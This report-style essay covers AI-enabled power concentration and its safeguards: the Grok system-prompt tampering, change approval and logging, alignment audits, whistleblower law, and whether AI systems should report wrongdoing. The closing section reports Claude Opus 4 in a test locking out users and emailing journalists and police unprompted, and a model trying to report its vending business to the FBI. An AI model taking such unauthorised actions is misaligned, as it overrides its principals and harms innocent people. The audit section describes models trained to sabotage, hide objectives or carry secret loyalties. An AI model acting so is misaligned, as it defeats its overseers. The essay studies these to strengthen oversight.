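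Exclusive access doesn't fit the present industry well. Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. Anyone who used one company's models to seize power would therefore face opponents with similar tools. Cotra isn't very reassured by this, because she thinks the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

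A company that tried to seize power would also face its own government, which would probably notice the danger and could intervene. Largely for this reason, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, estimates only about an 8% chance of extreme power concentration involving the leader of an AI company. It puts the total chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. These numbers are largely guesses, but the ranking makes sense, since a head of government already commands an army. The government is best able to stop a rogue company, but it could also be the greater danger.

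*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without any plot. If AI gradually replaced people as workers, soldiers and advisers, companies and governments would have less need to treat people well, and a search for conspirators would find nothing. This kind of gradual loss and a deliberate plot could each make the other worse, but they need different remedies. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a summary of the debate, notes that people who worry about power concentration disagree about whether deliberate plots or economic forces are the main danger.

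The hardest objection for Davidson and his co-authors to answer is that a leader who wanted to seize power could first remove the safeguards. They accept this, but reply that some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, cannot be changed without the other side's consent. They also expect many would-be usurpers to be opportunists, who would take power if it were easy but would not work for years to make it possible. This is a good reason to put safeguards in place early, though doing so offers less protection against someone determined and patient.

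### The changes to Grok

In 2025 xAI twice blamed the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok, on unauthorised changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to a model's conversations.

In February, users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders said that a new employee, who had worked at OpenAI, had made the change without asking anyone.

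The change in May was cruder. For several hours on 14 May, Grok inserted remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply, to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. Users noticed quickly because the replies were public and obviously off the subject, but they might never have noticed if Grok had been instructed to be slightly kinder to one politician.

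xAI explained the next day that someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. It admitted that this person had got around its review process for such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) records.

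xAI never publicly named the person responsible. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* called it "a real mystery who tinkered with Grok". The company also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Many people suspected Musk, who was born in South Africa and had promoted similar claims. No public evidence shows that he ordered the change. xAI's explanation fits a junior employee acting alone, a senior one abusing special access, or an engineer following an informal request from above. If Musk had asked for the change, it would be unclear what "unauthorised" meant at a company he controlled.

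xAI's change log could have settled most of this. A good log would show which account made the change, who approved it and how it avoided review. But if an engineer acted on someone else's orders, the log would show only the engineer's account. An investigator would also need staff messages from the preceding days and an interview with the account's owner. xAI knew the time of the change to within minutes, so it presumably had at least some of these records. It could have let an outsider read them and report how senior the person was without publishing a name.

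Publishing the prompts helped in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Outsiders could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI then removed that instruction, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). This time xAI did not blame a rogue employee. It later attributed the problem mainly to other code, which had given Grok additional instructions for 16 hours. The public prompt therefore did not show all the instructions Grok had received.

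### Recording and approving changes

A developer can make it much harder for one employee to tamper with a model by requiring others to approve the change. Suppose one employee in 50 would knowingly approve a harmful change. A rogue who needed approval from one randomly chosen colleague would have a 2% chance of getting it. If two had to approve, the chance would be 0.04%. The reviewers have to be chosen at random because a rogue who could choose them would pick friends.

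Requiring joint approval for every change would take a lot of staff time. If 1,000 researchers each made five changes a day and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would occupy about 100 people full-time. Developers could reserve the strictest rules for changes to models that the public or many employees use, and for changes to the approval system itself.

The log has to record emergency changes too, and nobody whose actions it covers should be able to edit it. Developers can also take a digital fingerprint of a finished model, a short code calculated from all the numbers that make it up. If anyone alters the model, its fingerprint will no longer match the original. Forethought recommends saving copies of the fingerprint in several safe places and regularly checking the model against them. This can detect only changes made after the fingerprint was taken, so it would not reveal a loyalty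 the model already had.

Separation of duties covers the earlier stages. One team might prepare the training data, another run the training and a third test the result, so that nobody controls the whole process. Forethought wants different human teams to keep control of different stages even after AI can do all the work. Otherwise a company could use AI to replace the people who might have noticed something wrong.

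Companies can apply similar rules to the AI itself. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (sn scratchpad, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposes treating models like employees who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence. His precautions include giving each model its own identity, limiting its access and logging what it does. These limits also restrict anyone who tries to misuse a model, unless that person can switch them off.

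### Published rules for a model's behaviour

Published rules help outsiders and employees recognise misconduct. If a company has said that its model will not favour any politician, outsiders who test the model and find favouritism have evidence of a fault or a broken promise. An engineer who is told to make the model favour a politician also has a reason to question the instruction.

Forethought wants models to obey the law, and to refuse to help anyone get around a developer's security or plant a secret loyalty. Planting a secret loyalty may be legal, so a rule that only required models to obey the law could fail to prevent it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a constitution, a description of how Claude should behave, under which Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

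Such rules have no effect on a model that doesn't follow them, like the "helpful-only" models that developers keep for research. Forethought suggests that developers log every request staff make to these models, require several people to approve access, or not train them at all. Reviewers should also check for patterns across many sessions, because each step in a plot might look like ordinary lobbying or security research.

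### What alignment audits have found

An alignment audit is a structured search for hidden or unintended objectives in a model. Researchers test audits by planting a harmless or carefully contained objective in a model and asking people who haven't been told the objective to find it.

In the best-known experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. The model had learned 52 false claims about what these programs liked. One, described in *Diff Mining* (2026), a later study of the same model, was that they preferred recipes containing chocolate, even when it was completely inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide its objective.

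Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only exchange text with the model, did not. This result suggests that auditors need more access than an ordinary customer has, though with so few teams, differences in skill could explain part of it.

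Later experiments gave mixed results:

| Experiment | Auditors and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | AI agents, on the same model, with training data and tools for examining its workings | One agent succeeded 13% of the time; groups that pooled their findings succeeded 42% of the time |
| Treutlein and colleagues, January 2026 | A researcher helped by an AI agent, on three saboteurs and two ordinary models | Identified all five correctly |
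| Sheshadri and colleagues, February 2026 | AI agents, on 56 models with hidden behaviours | 35.5% success through chat alone; 58% with the best extra tool |
| Lamerton and Roger, May 2026 | Text exchanges only, on models with a narrow secret loyalty | 0% when auditors didn't know whom the loyalty served; up to 17% of attempts when they did |

AI agents can repeat an audit many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agents tended to fixate on their early theories, so pooling their findings helped. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings were crucial to their success.

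Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, then tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. Within two hours, a researcher correctly sorted the saboteurs from the ordinary models, and was more than 97% sure about each saboteur. An AI agent working alone had flagged only one of the three. It had found clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when it averaged the results of about 2,100 conversations. The researcher found this evidence by reading the most suspicious ones.

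Nobody had trained those saboteurs to hide, but someone who planted a secret loyalty would want it to stay hidden. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models with hidden behaviours not to confess them. One of the 14 behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each agent looking for a model's behaviour could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Even with this generous scoring, success averaged 51% on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest.

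Secret loyalties were hardest to find in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), where the models favoured one politician only in certain circumstances. Auditors who used several standard questioning techniques never found the loyalty unless they knew the politician's name. When they did, the techniques' success rates ranged from 0 to 17% on the main models and never exceeded 3% on some harder versions.

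Even a 17% success rate is useful, because an auditor can try many times and needs only one clear discovery. Auditors could test for each person a developer's model might secretly serve, since the list is fairly short. It would include the chief executive, other founders, major investors and a few politicians. These tests would produce false leads, however. When Lamerton and Roger gave auditors the circumstances that triggered the loyalty as well as a name, the right name produced loyal behaviour in 18% of attempts and the wrong ones in 4% to 8%.

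Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. An AI monitor could pick out suspicious examples even when they were rare, though it made more mistakes as they became rarer. An auditor has to know the data are genuine, since a rogue could hand over a clean substitute. Developers should therefore fingerprint their training data before using them and give the fingerprint to someone outside the company.

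The benefit of seeing inside a model is less clear. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measured how well detectors could tell a model's lies from its honest answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations but no view of the model's workings, 0.92 with only 100 conversations and a view of one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and the internal layer. But in the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best tools worked only with text, and tools for examining a model's workings sometimes distracted the AI agents. Access to a model's workings can evidently provide good evidence, but investigators still have to interpret it correctly.

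Newer methods may make hidden objectives easier to find. *Diff Mining* compares the words a model favours before and after a stage of training. When applied to the model that Marks and colleagues built, it brought up words such as "chocolate", which pointed to the hidden objective. Auditors need the earlier version of the model to make this comparison, so developers should keep it.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes another method, which exposed planted objectives, such as promoting an imaginary dessert, in all six test runs. But the researchers compared conversations that displayed each objective with ones that didn't, so they already knew roughly where to look. The method therefore seems more useful for confirming a suspected objective than for discovering an unknown one.

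Audits can catch a careless saboteur, but a clean audit can't yet rule out a narrow loyalty that someone has carefully hidden. Developers are fairly open about these limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing among the company's methods and explains where each method falls short.

### Sharing access to powerful models

Sharing a powerful model with people outside its developer makes it less likely that one group will have capabilities nobody else can match. Who should get access depends on the capability. Forethought would give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems, and AI research tools to a developer's employees and its auditors. It would make help with strategy widely available, but restrict military capabilities and have several government bodies oversee them.

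More access also means more chances for theft or misuse. If each organisation with access had an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model each year, three organisations would have about a 3% chance of at least one loss a year, and 50 would have about a 39% chance. Giving access to a few independent organisations could provide much of the protection against exclusive access at a fairly low risk. They would have to be independent in practice, because three agencies that answered to the same president would do little to restrain that president.

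### Repairing a compromised model

A developer can easily reverse a bad system prompt, as xAI did in May 2025. If someone has trained a loyalty into the model, the developer may have to return to an earlier version and repeat months of work. It would also have to examine any models that the compromised one had helped to build.

Anthropic already uses Claude to generate training data, write research code, monitor other AI agents and assess new models, according to Treutlein and colleagues. A disloyal model could therefore have influenced both its successor and the tests meant to catch problems in it. Developers should record which models did each of these jobs and, where possible, have another company's model repeat the most important tests, since that model would be less likely to share the same loyalty.

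### When the chief executive is the rogue

Most of these checks are much weaker against a chief executive, because the people who operate them can lose their jobs for refusing an order.

| Check | How it could fail | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Joint approval | The approvers all work for the chief executive | An approver whom the chief executive cannot dismiss |
| Change log | Nobody outside the company reads it | A copy that goes automatically to an outsider |
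| Published rules | The chief executive rewrites them or uses a model that ignores them | Public notice before changes, and logs for every internal model |
| Alignment audit | The company chooses a friendly auditor or limits its access | A regulator chooses the auditor |
| Separation of duties | Every team takes orders from the same person, or AI replaces the teams | A legal duty to keep separate human teams |
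| Shared access | The company keeps its best model to itself | A law or contract that guarantees access |

Adding one independent reviewer can make an approval rule much more reliable. Suppose a chief executive could pressure half of the company's reviewers into approving a harmful change. A rule requiring two approvals would then fail 25% of the time, compared with 0.04% when the rogue was an ordinary employee. If the rule also required approval from an outsider with a 2% chance of giving in, it would fail 0.5% of the time. These figures hold only if the reviewers are chosen at random and decide separately, which a chief executive would try to prevent.

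The outsider also needs a way to tell someone with the power to act. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, but at some developers the founders' votes decide who sits on the board. Even an independent board may fail if it can't show staff and investors its evidence, as happened when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. An outside copy of the change log would give directors in that position evidence that doesn't depend on one colleague's word against another's.

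American policy has recently relied on companies to police themselves. In September 2026, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Such audits might catch a rogue engineer but would be much less likely to stop a chief executive who controlled the board.

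A rogue official could defeat some outside checks, for example by classifying the audit or choosing a loyal regulator. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. Large operations could require approval from several senior officers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Contracts can also ban particular uses, but Anthropic had no way to see whether the Pentagon was obeying its bans. Legislators or judges would need access to the logs to find out, and the official under suspicion could not be allowed to control that access.

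## Can employees and officials report what they see?

When a leader controls the logs and chooses the auditors, the people who have to carry out a hidden plan are the most likely to notice it. An engineer knows if a manager asked her to weaken a test, and an official knows which surveillance requests came from the White House. Regulators and journalists usually see only the finished product. Employees can miss a hidden plan too, because someone who writes one piece of code may never learn what it is for.

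### How often employees expose fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs or responsibilities as a result.

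The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found a similar share in a 2024 survey of mostly smaller frauds. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and about half of the tips came from employees, so employees exposed roughly a fifth of the cases this way. Both studies include only frauds that someone discovered, so they show that employees are an important source of evidence but not how many frauds employees saw and didn't report.

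### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise itself. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

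After Vox revealed the terms, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known the agreements contained that threat. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. The documents make his explanation less convincing, though he may have signed them without reading every clause. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former employees from their promises. Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 it said it was removing them and that people who had signed could speak freely about safety.

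In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to:

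- stop using agreements that ban criticism of the company over risks;
- let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not punish staff who reveal confidential information about risks to the public after other channels have failed.

The last request was the hardest for companies to accept, because it would let each employee decide when the other channels had failed. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which met part of the second request.

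### Dismissals since the letter

OpenAI's employees still have reason to wonder whether they can speak safely. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied.

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI said the three had violated policies on sensitive information, but gave no details. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack,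 although talking to METR was his job.

Koch (2026) adds in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who report problems at AI companies, and he sees the dismissals as evidence that developers cannot police themselves. Neither side has published the disputed messages, so there is not enough public evidence to show who is right about the dismissals. OpenAI could let an independent investigator read the messages. Until it does, other employees may well conclude it is safer to tell assessors as little as possible.

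### What the law protects

California's SB 53 and EU law both protect some people who report problems at AI developers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an equivalent federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025.

| Rules | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and California's general law | Employees | Violations of law; staff who manage the risk of critical incidents can also report catastrophic risks | State and federal authorities, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | Damages, court orders and legal fees; fines of up to $10,000 |
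| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and people who help them | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company or authorities; the public in some cases | Compensation and temporary court orders, with details set by each country |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal violations, security weaknesses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, the attorney general, Congress and managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

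SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and tell its officers and directors about reports every quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

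LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several weaknesses. One is that an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if she has good reason to think it could reach SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, such as more than 50 casualties. Few people could confidently estimate that for a new AI system. If one of OpenAI's incident responders had warned the state in June 2026 that the company's hacking tests were unsafe, she would have taken a serious legal risk, since a state official later said that even the attack on Hugging Face had not met the threshold for an incident report.

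The law is also poorly suited to reports about rogue leaders. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and other crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, but not those that a person directs. An employee who learned that an executive was planning to direct a cyberattack could still report it as a crime. But planting a secret loyalty in a model might not break any law, so an engineer who reported it would have to argue that it made the company's public statements about its risks false, or find some other violation.

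SB 53 doesn't clearly protect contractors, though developers often hire them to test models. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts covered them. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to private assessors, so it would probably not help a researcher who told METR more than OpenAI had authorised. New York's general whistleblower law is broader, covering both contractors and reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the danger is illegal.

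European law protects more people and gives them more options. The AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. People can go public if the authorities don't act on a report in time, usually within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. But a researcher fired in San Francisco might struggle to get her job back through a European court. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice could help her a little, because it counts not retaliating against people who report to the authorities as a sign of a healthy safety culture.

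### What a federal law would add

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect staff who reported "a substantial and specific danger", even if they did not predict 50 casualties. Companies could not use contracts to make employees give up these rights or take disputes to private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, contained its own version of the protections. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

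Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to one phrase. The bill protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could hold one meeting about the problem and argue that it had responded.

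The bill also doesn't clearly cover lost shares, which can be worth much more than salary. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year, spends six months out of work after an illegal dismissal and loses $3 million in shares that she had not yet earned. Double back pay would give her $400,000, but she might have to fight in court for the shares. Gitau and colleagues recommend covering equity explicitly. They also want to stop employers from using immigrants' visas to retaliate against them, extend the bill to employees of independent assessors, and fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation.

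The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. An employee who knew that Anthropic had misled investors about a dangerous model could report it to the SEC, which can also pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties. An employee who thought the model was dangerous, but believed Anthropic had described it accurately to investors, would have a much weaker claim.

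### Company policies

Companies can promise more than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored developers' whistleblowing policies out of 10, based partly on who could report, how easily they could find the policy, and whether it explained their right to go to outside authorities.

| Company | Overall | People covered | Access to the policy | Outside reporting |
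|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.9 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, published these scores in November 2025, before SB 53 required large developers to have anonymous channels. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had almost the same overall score for different reasons. OpenAI had published its policy. Anthropic had not, but its policy covered more kinds of people. Anthropic had described the policy in a survey for the institute and said it planned to share more.

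A good reporting policy can still fail in practice. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that reports at OpenAI go through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company in a dispute. AIWI's *AI Companies* found that none of the six developers it examined published the results of their reporting systems. Each could publish how many reports it receives each year, how many it upholds, how long it takes to resolve them, and how many people complain of retaliation. A small company might have to combine several years of figures to protect people's identities.

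Campbell and Pau report that when AIWI campaigned for companies to publish these policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

### Officials and contractors with secret clearances

People who work on classified AI projects have fewer lawful options, because giving secret information to a journalist can be a crime even if it reveals wrongdoing. An employee or contractor of an American intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law, to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee can approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency and follow its security instructions.

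This process can break down when a complaint concerns someone powerful. On 12 August 2019, an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the committees after consulting the White House and the Justice Department. The committees received it on 25 September, more than six weeks after the officer filed it. The law intended this to take three weeks. The committees might never have learned of the complaint if the inspector general had not told them it existed.

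An official's objection to an agency's use of AI might also fail to count as an urgent concern, because the law excludes disagreements over policy. If government lawyers had secretly decided that a surveillance programme was legal, the agency could describe a complaint about it as a policy disagreement.

Retaliation is illegal, but an employee with a security clearance usually has to seek help from an inspector general instead of suing. An agency can end someone's career by revoking their clearance, and courts rarely review those decisions. Trump's dismissals of inspectors general in 2025 may have made employees less willing to rely on them.

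Employees of military contractors have separate protections for reporting illegal or dangerous conduct, but these exclude work for intelligence agencies. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how the customer, as well as the employer, could put pressure on such an employee. For example, an engineer at an AI company could report that the military is breaking a contract's ban on mass surveillance, and an angry official could tell the company to remove her from the project. On 21 May 2026, the U.S. Senate passed a bill to protect contractors when a federal employee orders a reprisal. That month a House subcommittee also proposed a Pentagon system for reporting AI incidents, with protection for those who used it, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), though many details were vague.

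### How many people can keep a secret?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how quickly secrets leak. Suppose *N* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. The expected rate of leaks per year is

*φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ,

and the chance of at least one leak within *t* years is

*L* = 1 − *e*^(−*tφ*).

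Grimes's lowest estimate of *p*, the chance that any one person leaks the secret in a given year, is 4.09 in a million. If 5,000 people know the secret, the yearly chance of a leak, *φ*, is about 0.0202, so the chance of a leak within five years is 1 − *e*^(−0.101), or 9.6%. If only 20 people know, the five-year chance is about 0.04%.

| Annual chance of a leak per person | 5,000 people, five years | 20 people, five years |
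|---|---|---|
| 4.09 in a million (lowest estimate) | 9.6% | 0.04% |
| 2.45 in 10,000 (highest estimate) | 97% | 2.4% |

These estimates are very uncertain because Grimes based them on only three scandals: the NSA's internet surveillance, misleading forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The estimates also make leaks look more common than they are, because the sample includes only secrets that were exposed.

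The lowest estimate, for the NSA, may instead be too low, because Grimes counted all 30,000 employees as if they knew the secret. If only 1,000 did, the same calculation would put each person's annual chance of leaking it at about 1.2 in 10,000, 30 times higher. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk and decides independently, though one person talking may encourage others. And a leak doesn't guarantee that anyone acts. Frederic Whitehurst, the FBI scientist who exposed the forensic scandal, had first written hundreds of letters to his superiors.

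Small groups keep secrets much better than large ones, and that finding is more reliable than any of these percentages. When leaks are rare, their probability is roughly proportional to the number of people who know. At Grimes's lowest estimate, reducing 5,000 witnesses to 20 makes a leak within five years about 235 times less likely. At his highest, a leak among 5,000 people is almost certain, and the same reduction makes it about 40 times less likely. A leader could reduce the number of witnesses by giving AI systems the work that once required thousands of people. The chance of a leak could fall even further if the leader chose the 20 most loyal employees.

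AI workers may leave more written evidence than human ones. OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages and files that helped METR reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. But a leader who wanted secrecy could delete such records or keep investigators away, while a human employee who stayed silent at first could still go to a regulator later.

### Could AI systems report wrongdoing?

An AI system that reported serious misconduct could replace some of the missing witnesses. Models have already tried this without permission. In a 2025 safety test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to email, told it to act boldly and showed it evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The model sometimes locked the users out of their systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic disclosed this behaviour itself and had not intended it.

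Models can also misunderstand what they see. In a simulation by the company Andon Labs, an earlier Claude model ran a vending-machine business and decided to close it. When the business kept paying its daily $2 fee, the model tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. Newer models are more capable but may still lack the context to tell a crime from a test, a joke or an authorised investigation.

Even an accurate system would produce many false accusations if real plots were rare. Suppose an AI monitor reviews a million work sessions a year, ten of which involve serious misconduct. If it detects 90% of those and wrongly flags one innocent session in 1,000, it will produce nine correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its reports will be right. Sending every report to the police would harm innocent people and teach the police to ignore the system.

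People could also exploit the reports. An employee could plant false evidence to get a rival into trouble, or a foreign government could feed a model fake documents to provoke an investigation of its developer. A chief executive could use the same monitoring to identify human whistleblowers, or order engineers to make the model ignore his conduct. A model secretly loyal to him might ignore it without any new instruction.

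Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts that unauthorised reporting of severe misconduct might be justified in principle after other options have failed. For now, though, it tells Claude to rule this out almost entirely, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough and society has no system for handling such reports. Claude can still object or refuse to take part. This restriction is sensible while false alarms are common, but refusing does not by itself let anyone outside the company know what Claude was asked to do.

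Developers could instead let models send concerns to a few approved people, who would check the evidence before accusing anyone. At least one recipient should work outside the company and have the right to see the original records, so that a chief executive could not suppress every report. Developers should let models report only severe misconduct, such as planting a hidden loyalty in a model or disabling safeguards without approval, and should keep ordinary complaints and staff members' contacts with regulators out of the system. To test the system, an outside assessor could stage realistic plots and innocent activity, then publish how many of each the models reported.
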